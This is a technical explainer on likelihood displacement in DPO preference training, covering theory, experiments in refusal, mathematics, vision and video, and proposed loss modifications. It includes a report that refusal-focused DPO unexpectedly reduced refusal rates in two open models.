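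Nested logit also makes the outcome depend on similarity, but in the opposite direction. When one option in a nest of similar options becomes less appealing, the others in the nest gain more than their proportional share, whereas in the two-dimensional example similar words lose probability together.

Adding an unseen word, "Nope", shows the difference. Its unembedding is $(-1.5, 2.1)$, halfway between those of "No" and "Never". With the hidden embedding at $(1.6, 3.6)$ as before, the starting probabilities are 0.43 for "No", 0.18 for "Never", 0.28 for "Nope" and 0.11 for "Yes". The alignment of "Nope" is −1.92, so its score falls too. After the hidden embedding moves by half the difference between "No" and "Never", the combined probability of those two words has fallen by 0.16.

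| Forecast | Diversion ratio of Nope | Diversion ratio of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Nested logit, with "Yes" in a nest of its own | above 0.72 | below 0.28 |
| Movement of the hidden embedding | −0.62 | 1.62 |

"Yes" gains more probability than the pair loses, because "Nope" loses probability too. Plain logit already predicts too much substitution within the group of negative answers, and nested logit predicts even more.

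Nested logit and the embedding model describe different events. In nested logit, one bus becomes less attractive while the other buses stay as good as they were, so most of the lost riders move to them. Training on "No" and "Never" is more like a bus strike. It changes something all the negative answers share, so they all become less attractive and probability moves to other kinds of answers, as riders would turn to cars. The direction of the change also matters in the embedding model, because the difference between the chosen and rejected responses determines which other responses gain. Nested logit cannot represent this effect, since Steenburgh showed that the reason an option loses appeal does not affect substitution in that model.

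Still, similar responses don't always fall together. In the experiments with "Yes" and "No", most of the gains went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is closer to what nested logit predicts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for longer texts. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and lightly edited versions of it became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. A near-copy of the chosen response will gain if it shares the features that distinguish that response from the rejected one, but it will lose if it mainly shares features common to both and training makes those features less likely.

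### Predicting which long responses gain

The rule for single tokens can be applied before training, since it needs only the unembeddings and the pair. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a corresponding formula for any unseen response $z$. It contains the alignment of $z$'s first token and the inner products of $z$'s hidden embeddings with those of the chosen and rejected responses, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. In the formula for the chosen response, these coefficients are mostly positive, but nobody knows which signs are typical for an arbitrary response. Similarity to the chosen response can therefore raise or lower the probability of $z$, and Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which responses will gain probability.

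Sharing an opening with the chosen response generally pushes a response's probability up, and sharing one with the rejected response pushes it down. For example, if the chosen refusal begins "I cannot" and the rejected one begins "I will not", other continuations of "I cannot" get some upward push. They may still not gain probability, because this push is only one of several terms.

The formulas also describe only the direction of change at one moment. In OLMo-1B, the token gaining the most probability changed from "Yes" to a form of "no" within 25 steps, so a forecast based on the first few steps would have predicted the wrong final token. The theory treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, so two different texts affect each other only through the unembeddings they share. In a real network, they also share all the layers that produce their hidden embeddings. An update to those layers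 can directly move the embedding of an unseen response in a direction that the formulas do not include.

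## When the shift causes unintended behaviour and when it is harmless

The formulas cannot yet predict which long responses will gain probability, so researchers have had to train models and observe how they behave. In one experiment, training meant to make models refuse harmful requests made them comply more often. But in other experiments, models improved even though both responses in a pair became less likely.

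A fall in the chosen response's probability does harm only if the responses that gain are worse, on average, than those that lose. Suppose every response has a value $v$, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ be the amounts of probability that the chosen and the rejected response lose, $L$ their sum, and $D_k$ the diversion ratio of any other response $k$. The average value of what the model writes then changes by

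$$L\left(\sum_k D_k v_k \;-\; \frac{\ell_+ v_+ + \ell_- v_-}{L}\right)$$

The sum is the average value of the responses that gain, and the fraction is the average value of the probability lost. (For long texts, the same formula works with groups of equivalent responses.)

In the earlier example, the chosen response falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, so 40% of the lost probability comes from the chosen response. If the chosen response is a correct solution and the rejected one is wrong, the model improves as long as more than 40% of the lost probability goes to correct solutions. If both responses are good refusals of a harmful request, the model gets worse when any of the lost probability goes to an answer that complies.

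### Refusal training that led to compliance

Razin and colleagues tested displacement on a task where it is easy to tell good responses from bad ones. They used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two open models that already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one, though picking at random gave similar results. The team held out 15% of the prompts for testing.

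In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As the DPO loss fell, the chosen responses lost probability and the models refused less. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on the test prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes a case where Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency before training, but complied afterwards. Refusal was the only goal here, whereas safety training often trades some helpfulness for more refusals, or the reverse.

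If all other responses had grown by the same factor, as in proportional substitution, the refusal rate would hardly have changed, because the two exact texts in a pair have almost no probability to lose. Refusals outside the pairs must have lost probability too, as "Nope" did along with "No" and "Never" in the two-dimensional example.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs where both responses were refusals, and separately only on pairs where neither was. Refusal rates dropped both times, as they had with the full dataset. The first result fits the embedding theory. The second is harder to explain, because if probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made refusals more likely. The probability may have gone to other non-refusals instead, and this change may then have spread to prompts that the models used to refuse.

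The team compared three ways of preventing the damage:

- They added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This stopped the drop in refusals.
- They trained on "gold" pairs, which contain responses from a range of other models and labels from human raters. The chosen responses then gained probability, and the models did not become less safe.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using the version of this similarity measure that corrects for length. This raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did.

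Filtering gave similar results when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when it kept more. One possible reason is a shortage of mixed pairs, which contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. These were rare and tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. If Llama refused 74.4% of the time when it wrote the training responses, and more than 70% of its pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9% of the pairs could have been mixed. Filtering therefore removed harmful pairs and also increased the share of mixed pairs, which taught the model to prefer refusing. That increase cannot be the whole explanation, since pairs of two refusals did damage on their own.

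This is a problem for developers who train a model in several rounds on its own responses. As the model refuses more reliably, more of its new pairs will consist of two refusals, so later rounds of safety training may be riskier than the first.

### Correct solutions that become less likely

Mathematics might seem just as vulnerable, because most changes to a correct solution make it wrong. Suppose a solution has eight steps at which a wrong token would ruin the answer. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95 solves 66% of such problems, but at 0.93 it solves only 56%. *Smaug* linked the fall in the preferred response's probability to pairs that differ in only a few places, and in mathematics a single digit can separate a right solution from a wrong one.

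Pang and colleagues measured accuracy as well as probability when they trained Llama-2-70b-chat on school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised, on the dataset's own solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised, on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after supervised training on the chosen solutions | 60.3% |
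| DPO with an added supervised term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO raised accuracy by 6.2 points even though the correct solutions in its training pairs became less likely. The model must therefore have become more likely to reach right answers through other solutions. A problem usually has only one right answer but many correct written solutions, so one of those solutions can become less likely without making the model less likely to answer correctly.

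Still, DPO gained much less than it could have from the same pairs. Adding the supervised term made the chosen solutions more likely, still widened the margin, and raised accuracy by 11.3 points. This suggests that displacement limited DPO's gain. The term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because supervised training alone reached only 65.2%. Pang and colleagues suggest that supervised training falls short because it also makes wrong solutions more likely, and they measured this increase. Three further rounds with fresh pairs raised accuracy to 81.6%.

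The size of the drop in probability predicted accuracy poorly. Chosen solutions lost more probability when DPO followed a supervised phase, but accuracy was only 1.5 points lower, which is close to the sampling error for a test of this size.

Later reinforcement learning experiments by Deng and Zhu and their colleagues also suggest that the harm varies, because penalizing wrong solutions sometimes made correct ones less likely but helped overall.

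### Descriptions that drift from the image

Models that answer questions about images can also describe objects that are not in the picture. For example, a model that has seen many descriptions of dinner tables may mention a fork that isn't there. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO encourages such mistakes by moving probability from words that the image supports to words that are common in similar texts.

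They trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 320,000 pairs. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses with full access to the image. The model being trained wrote the rejected ones under worse conditions, for example by continuing the opening of the chosen response without the image. An identical opening does not affect DPO's margin because its tokens have the same probabilities in both responses, so any damage must come from the text after they diverge.

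Under DPO, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected responses' average fell to about −25. Huang and colleagues' loss, ACPO, reduces the push against the rejected response once the margin reaches a target that depends on the two responses' lengths. With ACPO, the chosen reward stayed near +10 and the rejected reward near −20.

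The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in an image.

| Model | Before training | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models slightly worse at this task. But it improved the larger model's score for following instructions from 0.480 to 0.500, and its score for reading English text in images from 0.456 to 0.479. ACPO improved both scores further, to 0.570 and 0.485.

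The reward curves only partly support the explanation. The implicit reward is the log-ratio times $\beta$, and $\beta$ is 0.1 here, so a chosen reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still about 20 log units more likely than under the reference model. Their probability had fallen from its peak but not below its starting level, so this is not likelihood displacement by the usual definition.

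IPO, the variant with a squared loss, hardly changed the chosen reward, yet the larger model scored 88.71 on POPE after IPO training, well above its score after DPO. A model can therefore avoid these errors without making the chosen responses much more likely. DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by about 250, and this extreme drop may have caused more of the errors than any change in the likelihood of the chosen responses.

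Huang and colleagues also tracked attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input when predicting the next token. As answers grew longer, the DPO model gave less weight to the image than the ACPO model did. This fits their explanation, but it does not show which words gained probability. The training data are private, so the experiment is hard to repeat.

### Better videos with lower probabilities

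Video diffusion models start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, predicting a bell-shaped distribution for the next, slightly cleaner version. They do not choose among tokens and have no softmax over possible videos, so the squeezing calculation does not apply directly. Yet Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, found that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected videos fell when they trained VideoCrafter-v2 with VideoDPO, a version of DPO for video.

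A simple example shows how widening the margin can make both videos less likely. Suppose that each video is a single number, with the chosen one at 0 and the rejected one at 1, and that the model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred halfway between them. Moving the centre to 0 makes the chosen video more likely and the rejected one less likely. The margin, which is the difference between their log-likelihoods, keeps growing as the centre moves further left. At −1, the margin is 1.5, but the chosen video's log-likelihood is 0.375 lower than at the start and the rejected one's is 1.875 lower.

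If the rejected video is at 0.5 instead, the centre has to move from 0.25 to −2.75 to reach the same margin, and the chosen video loses 3.75 log units. The more alike the two videos are, the further the centre has to move past the chosen one.

Xu, Kai and colleagues likewise blame pairs with small margins. They found that an update changes the probabilities of both videos in such a pair in almost the same way, so lowering the rejected video's probability also lowers the chosen one's. They also use the term "likelihood displacement" for pairs with large margins, where the gradient shrinks and the chosen video stops gaining probability. This is broader than the usual meaning, which requires the chosen video to lose probability.

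The winning and losing videos in a preference pair can be very similar. *DenseDPO* (2025) describes pairs based on the same real video, in which many pixels are identical. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the repetition in video data also worsens displacement in language models that take video as input.

The videos improved despite the fall in probability. Xu, Kai and colleague​s compared two models before and after VideoDPO on eight automatic measures of quality. VideoCrafter-v2 improved on all eight, and Wanx2.1-14B improved on seven. Three of the measures came from VideoAlign, the scoring system also used to choose the winning and losing videos for training, so improvement on those was expected. On the other five measures, nine of the ten results across the two models were improvements.

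Xu, Kai and colleagues' method weakens the push against the rejected video when the chosen and rejected videos are hard to tell apart, and adds a direct push towards the chosen one when the margin is large. It scored higher than VideoDPO on every measure for both models. As in mathematics, plain DPO improved the models but missed much of the possible gain.

### Displacement towards the supplied document

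Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SSFO* that displacement can be useful. They wanted models to answer questions from a document supplied with the prompt, without mixing in facts learned in earlier training. For each training pair, they had the model answer the same question with and without the document, and used the answer written with the document as the chosen response, so they needed no human labels. They started with 900 questions and discarded those the model could not answer, which left about 800 pairs.

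During DPO, both answers became less likely given the question and the document. Tang and colleagues consider this harmless because the chosen answer is itself imperfect and may still contain claims from memory. They use Razin and colleagues' alignment rule for single tokens to argue that words from the document should gain more probability than words from memory.

They also tried a stronger version that multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $\lambda$ above 1:

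$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \lambda\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ includes the document. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the plain DPO loss stays the same, but the loss in this version decreases. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a joint fall of 10 log units reduces the loss as much as widening the margin by 5 log units does in plain DPO.

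The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tests. NQ-Swap alters facts in documents so that the correct answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. In MemoTrap, the model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as completing "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" instead of "yourself".

| Model and test | Before training | SSFO | SSFO with $\lambda > 1$ |
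|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 73.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MemoTrap | 73.6 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Swap | 79.4 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MemoTrap | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Swap | 67.8 | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MemoTrap | 34.3 | 37.2 | 46.9 |

The plain version of SSFO improved every score in the table. It also raised Llama's score slightly, from 2.54 to 2.70, on FollowBench, which tests the more general skill of following instructions.

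It is less clear that displacement caused the improvement. Tang and colleagues measured token probabilities on MemoTrap and found that the word the prompt asked for gained probability while the remembered word lost it, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The measurement is valuable because few studies record where the probability goes. But the other tokens hardly changed, so a gain for one word had to come largely from the other, which made a negative correlation almost inevitable. The benefit of a larger $\lambda$ doesn't settle the matter either, because a larger $\lambda$ also pushes harder against answers from memory, which could help even if the chosen answers did not become less likely.

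### Conditions that separate the cases

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, and they infer that displacement is often benign there. Results from other groups fit this view. Plain DPO beat the starting model in five of the six settings that Imai and colleagues tested. Those five include both settings that used Anthropic-HH, the dataset on which Mouiche and Bahi saw the probabilities of both responses fall steeply in a smaller model. A request for travel advice has many good answers, so when one becomes less likely, another can easily take its place.

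Having many acceptable responses does not by itself make displacement safe, though. There are many ways to refuse a harmful request, but in the refusal experiment they lost probability together. Alternatives help only if training does not lower their probability along with that of the chosen response. A school mathematics problem usually has only one right answer, yet accuracy rose under DPO because the model reached that answer through solutions other than the chosen one.

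Pairs of similar responses add to the risk in two ways. Both responses are more likely to lose probability if the model represents them alike, and there is little to gain from this if they are similar in quality. Most pairs in the refusal experiment had both problems. In SSFO, the two answers differed in what training was meant to change, and lowering the probability of the rejected one was useful in itself.

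The model's behaviour before training also affects the outcome but does not fully determine it. Llama already complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests and Gemma with about a fifth, but on most prompts the most likely response was a refusal. If probability had simply shifted towards the most likely response, refusals would have tended to become more likely. They became less likely instead, which favours the explanation based on embeddings, although squeezing acts on individual tokens and could still have contributed.

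Most of the evidence on displacement comes from open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The main exceptions are the 70-billion-parameter model in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment and the 14-billion-parameter models for images and video, but those experiments did not identify which responses gained probability. Tang and colleagues tested SSFO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest gained 15.7 points on MemoTrap and 13.9 on NQ-Swap, while the largest gained 0.4 and 5.7. The refusal experiment, which gives the clearest evidence of harm, used only models with roughly 2 billion or 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how models much larger than these would respond to the same training.

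## Changes to data and loss, and what they show

Each explanation of likelihood displacement suggests a remedy, and researchers have tried them all. If the loss does not determine the pair's total probability, an added constraint should. If pushing down unlikely responses causes the displacement, pushing them down less strongly should reduce it. If the displacement comes from pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, choosing different pairs should help. Developers can use these remedies to keep the chosen response's probability from falling without a better model of the judge. Most of the remedies limit how much probability leaves the pair, and very few influence which unseen responses receive it.

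### Supporting the chosen response

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. If $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, so that the margin is $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+ - \Delta^- - \lambda\max(0,-\Delta^+)\big]\Big)$$

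When the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, the bracket equals $(1+\lambda)\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, so the penalty makes the upward push on that response $1+\lambda$ times as strong. The chosen response can still become less likely. With $\lambda = 4$, the loss stays the same if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 50.

*Rethinking DPO* tested DPO-Positive in its toy experiment with four prompts. The chosen responses no longer lost probability, but on one prompt the chosen response hardly gained any. Unseen responses gained probability on the same two prompts as under plain DPO. Keeping the chosen responses from losing probability therefore did not control where the rejected responses' probability went.

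Another remedy from 2024 adds the ordinary supervised loss, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This term produced the large gain in Pang, Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and *Rethinking DPO* lists NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 among the models trained with it. The weight on the upward push becomes $\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta) + \alpha$, while the weight on the downward push stays at $\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the upward push is initially 21 times as strong as the downward push. As the margin widens, the DPO weight shrinks toward zero while $\alpha$ stays constant, so the model is increasingly trained just to imitate the chosen responses.

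Unlike DPO-Positive, this term specifies where probability should go, since its minimum puts all of it on the chosen response. In *Rethinking DPO*'s long run on about 600 pairs, adding the term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model. Developers rarely want a model that recites one training text, so the term is useful only if training stops well before its minimum.

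In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of the rejected response instead:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+ - f\,\Delta^-\big]\Big), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

Plain DPO's loss does not change when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. In DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$, a joint fall of 10 log units raises the loss as much as narrowing the margin by 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the inner product of the two responses' gradients is positive, one small step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response with a higher log-probability than one step of DPO does. The difference is proportional to $1-f$ and to the inner product, which was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. However, the model usually learns less about which response is better, because the rejected response's probability falls more slowly.

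They trained two models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks answers to two-part questions out of 10.

| Value of $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

A low $f$ clearly lowers the scores, but when $f$ is near 1 they go up and down without a pattern. The effect on probability was much larger. On test data, the tokens of the chosen responses had a typical probability of about 5% under DPO and 22% under DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$. Yet neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at that setting. Displacement can therefore shrink a lot without any visible gain in quality, which fits the view that much of it is benign on general requests.

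Yang and colleagues also tried $f = 1.05$, which rewards lowering the probability of both responses, and the model soon produced unreadable text. A similar factor above 1 helped Tang and colleagues' models, but those were trained on about 800 pairs, whereas UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000. Rewarding displacement may therefore be tolerable only when training on few pairs.

### Constraining the pair's total

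DPO-Shift still gives one equation for two probabilities. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, the first version of *C2-DPO*, add a second equation:

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y^+)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y^-)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is any function that always rises or always falls. If both probabilities moved in the same direction, the left side would change but the right side would not, so the equation would no longer hold. Since a perfect solution must also widen the margin, the chosen response has to become more likely and the rejected one less likely.

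They tested two choices of $\varphi$. The identity, $\varphi(p) = p$, keeps the pair's total probability fixed. In the running example, where both responses start at 0.10 and the label requires a ratio of 4 to 1, it gives 0.16 and 0.04 and leaves 0.80 for the unseen responses. The logarithm keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, which gives 0.20 and 0.05. The total for unseen responses then falls to 0.75, so this constraint moves probability into the pair. Neither constraint determines how the remaining probability is divided among the unseen responses.

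In training, the constraint becomes a penalty. The logarithmic version adds $\lambda(\Delta^+ + \Delta^-)^2$ to the DPO loss, with $\lambda = 0.0002$. For the log-ratios Mouiche and Bahi measured, −11.90 and −26.35, this penalty would be about 0.29, which is substantial compared with the initial DPO loss of 0.69.

The logarithmic version did better than the identity version when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared answers from each with a DPO model's answers on 200 prompts. It also beat DPO, DPO-Positive and two other remedies on MT-Bench. The identity version may have done worse because it barely lets the probability of a long chosen response rise. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −247 and the rejected one −259, close to the averages that Sasaki and Sato recorded in GPT-2 Medium. Even if the rejected response lost all its probability, the chosen response's probability would rise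 by less than a thousandth of a percent.

The logarithmic constraint would prevent any learning if it were enforced exactly on every possible pair of samples from the reference model. Such samples lose log-probability on average whenever the policy changes, so keeping $\Delta^+ + \Delta^-$ at zero for every pair would force the policy to match the reference model. The policy can still learn when the constraint is applied as a mild penalty on a finite dataset.

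Asadi and colleagues also report an observation that weighs against their own method. Raising the chosen response's probability did not always produce the best model, and the best performance usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers too. They do not identify those answers.

Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, sets a floor under the chosen response in a different way. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

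$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

The mixture stays above $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$ however unlikely the rejected response becomes. The loss rises if the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the mixture falls below its starting value. To prevent that, the chosen response must keep at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose at most half, which is a drop of 0.69 in the log-probability of the whole response. The proof assumes a single pair and a loss that never rises. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on a particular pair rises, and the guarantee then no longer holds for that pair.

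In the running example, the perfect solutions for a soft label of 80% now satisfy

$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) = 0.20 + 2\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

The line no longer reaches zero, but the pair's total can still range from 0.20 to 1. With hard labels, the only minimum puts all probability on the chosen response, as with the likelihood term.

The mixture also weakens the downward push on the rejected response. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio of the downward push to the upward push is $\pi_\theta(y^-)/(\pi_\theta(y^-)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-))$. This ratio is one half at the start and about 1% once the rejected response has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability. If squeezing causes the damage, the weaker push should help by itself, so a good result for BDPO would support the gradient account as much as the underdetermination account.

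In the experiment with 600 pairs, the pair's total probability stayed high and stable under BDPO, and the policy stayed close to the reference model. The next table gives scores from separate, ordinary training runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 precise instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
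|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scores highest in every column, but it beats DPO by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. With 541 instructions, sampling error alone is close to two points, and each training run was done only once.

### Penalties that cover every response

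The remedy that follows most directly from the underdetermination account is to restore the missing penalty on unseen responses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that uses labels and a regulariser that does not. Computing the full regulariser would require every possible response, so the paper groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is simply 1 minus the total probability of the responses in the data.

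For pairs, the method amounts to DPO with invented comparisons. In addition to using the real label, the loss compares each response with the hyper response and treats the two as tied, although no labeller judged these ties. The hyper response has the same role as the option of buying nothing in models of demand, except that real shoppers do choose that option.

Guo and colleagues prove that the method gives every response in the data the same probability as the full regulariser would. It also fixes the total probability of the unseen responses, but not how that total is divided among them, which the full regulariser would determine. If refusals and compliant answers outside the pair have a total probability of 0.76, the loss is the same however that 0.76 is divided between them. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since most unseen responses start with tiny probabilities and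 the total is bounded.

For long texts, that bound has little force. The unseen responses start with almost all the probability and end with almost all of it, so the hyper response's log-ratio is practically zero whatever training does. An invented tie between the chosen response and the hyper response then contributes

$$\log\big(2\cosh(\beta\Delta^+/2)\big)$$

which is smallest when the chosen response keeps its reference probability. The rejected response gets a matching term. In practice, then, the method anchors each response in the pair to its own starting point, and the rest of the distribution receives no direct guidance.

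Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over several values of $\beta$. The pairwise version of their method scored 29.0 on IFEval and 6.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 19.2 and 5.52 for DPO. It scored half a point lower than DPO on ARC, a set of science questions. On Anthropic-HH, a Pythia-6.9B model trained with DPO wrote longer responses and won fewer comparisons as training went on, while both measures stayed steady under the new method. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing length to underdetermination. But KTO, which scores responses individually and should not be underdetermined, also increased the average length from 113.6 to 235.6, so growing length is a doubtful sign of underdetermination.

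Their test with unbalanced data reveals more about the mechanism. They labelled each response as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, then discarded 99% of the good ones, so that training consisted almost entirely of downward pushes. With the settings that had worked on the full data, the model produced repeated and meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. A stronger regulariser raised the win rate to 57.2%. Discarding 99% of the bad responses instead did no such damage, and the win rate was 48.9% without any adjustment. The squeezing account predicts this asymmetry, and the stronger regulariser worked by limiting the downward pushes.

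Pipano and colleagues change the shape of the penalty rather than its coverage. They replace the KL divergence with $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, where KL corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$. They prove two conditions:

- The slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Otherwise the derivation no longer leads to a loss of the DPO type.
- The minimum of $f$ must lie at $t = 1$ or above. Otherwise the shortened penalty makes both responses in the pair less likely.

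Their choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, has its minimum exactly at 1. Writing $t^+$ and $t^-$ for the ratios of policy to reference probability, the resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t^+}{t^+} - \beta\,\frac{\log t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

It resembles DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, had these win rates against the untrained model:

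| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less. Of those whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling in each later pass, compared with 99.63% under DPO. SquaredPO avoided the damage of long training, but it hardly improved the model. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

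The comparison used the same $\beta$ of 0.01 for both losses. At that value, reaching an implied preference of 99% by lowering only the rejected response takes a fall of 4.6 log units with SquaredPO and about 460 with DPO. Some of SquaredPO's resistance may therefore come from needing a smaller change, and a larger $\beta$ would also reduce the change DPO needs.

Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved their condition on the minimum of $f$ to be necessary but not sufficient. The running example shows how both responses can still lose probability. With $\beta = 1$ and a soft label of 80%, the SquaredPO loss is at its minimum if the chosen response falls from 0.10 to 0.0104 and the rejected one to 0.0100, a drop of about nine tenths for each. As with DPO, the loss does not determine which other responses should gain.

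### Balancing the two pushes

DPO-Positive, the likelihood term, DPO-Shift and BDPO all alter the strength of the upward push relative to the downward one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how strong each should be. If a loss gives the upward push a weight $d_+$ and the downward push a weight $d_-$, then in very small steps on a single pair the log-probabilities change at the rates

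$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+) = d_+\|g^+\|^2 - d_-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^-) = d_+\langle g^+,g^-\rangle - d_-\|g^-\|^2$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. When $\rho$ is positive, the chosen response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls exactly if

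$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_+}{d_-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain.

In DPO the two weights are equal, so the chosen response's probability falls only if the rejected response's gradient is more than $1/\rho$ times as long as the chosen response's. Similar gradient directions alone are therefore not enough. Rejected responses have longer gradients when they contain more tokens or when the model gives them low probability, which makes its prediction errors larger. The condition combines the similarity account, which concerns $\rho$, with the squeezing account, which concerns unlikely responses.

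Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected one's has length 3, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Under DPO with both weights at 1, the chosen response changes at a rate of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the rejected one at $1.5 - 9 = -7.5$. The band for the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight runs from 1.5 to 6. DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ gives a ratio of only 1.05, which is too low for this pair; $f$ would have to be below 0.67. Adding a likelihood term can push the ratio above the band, because the ratio grows as the DPO weight shrinks. In the runs that Chen and colleagues plot, a loss with such a term often reached or passed the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more likely.

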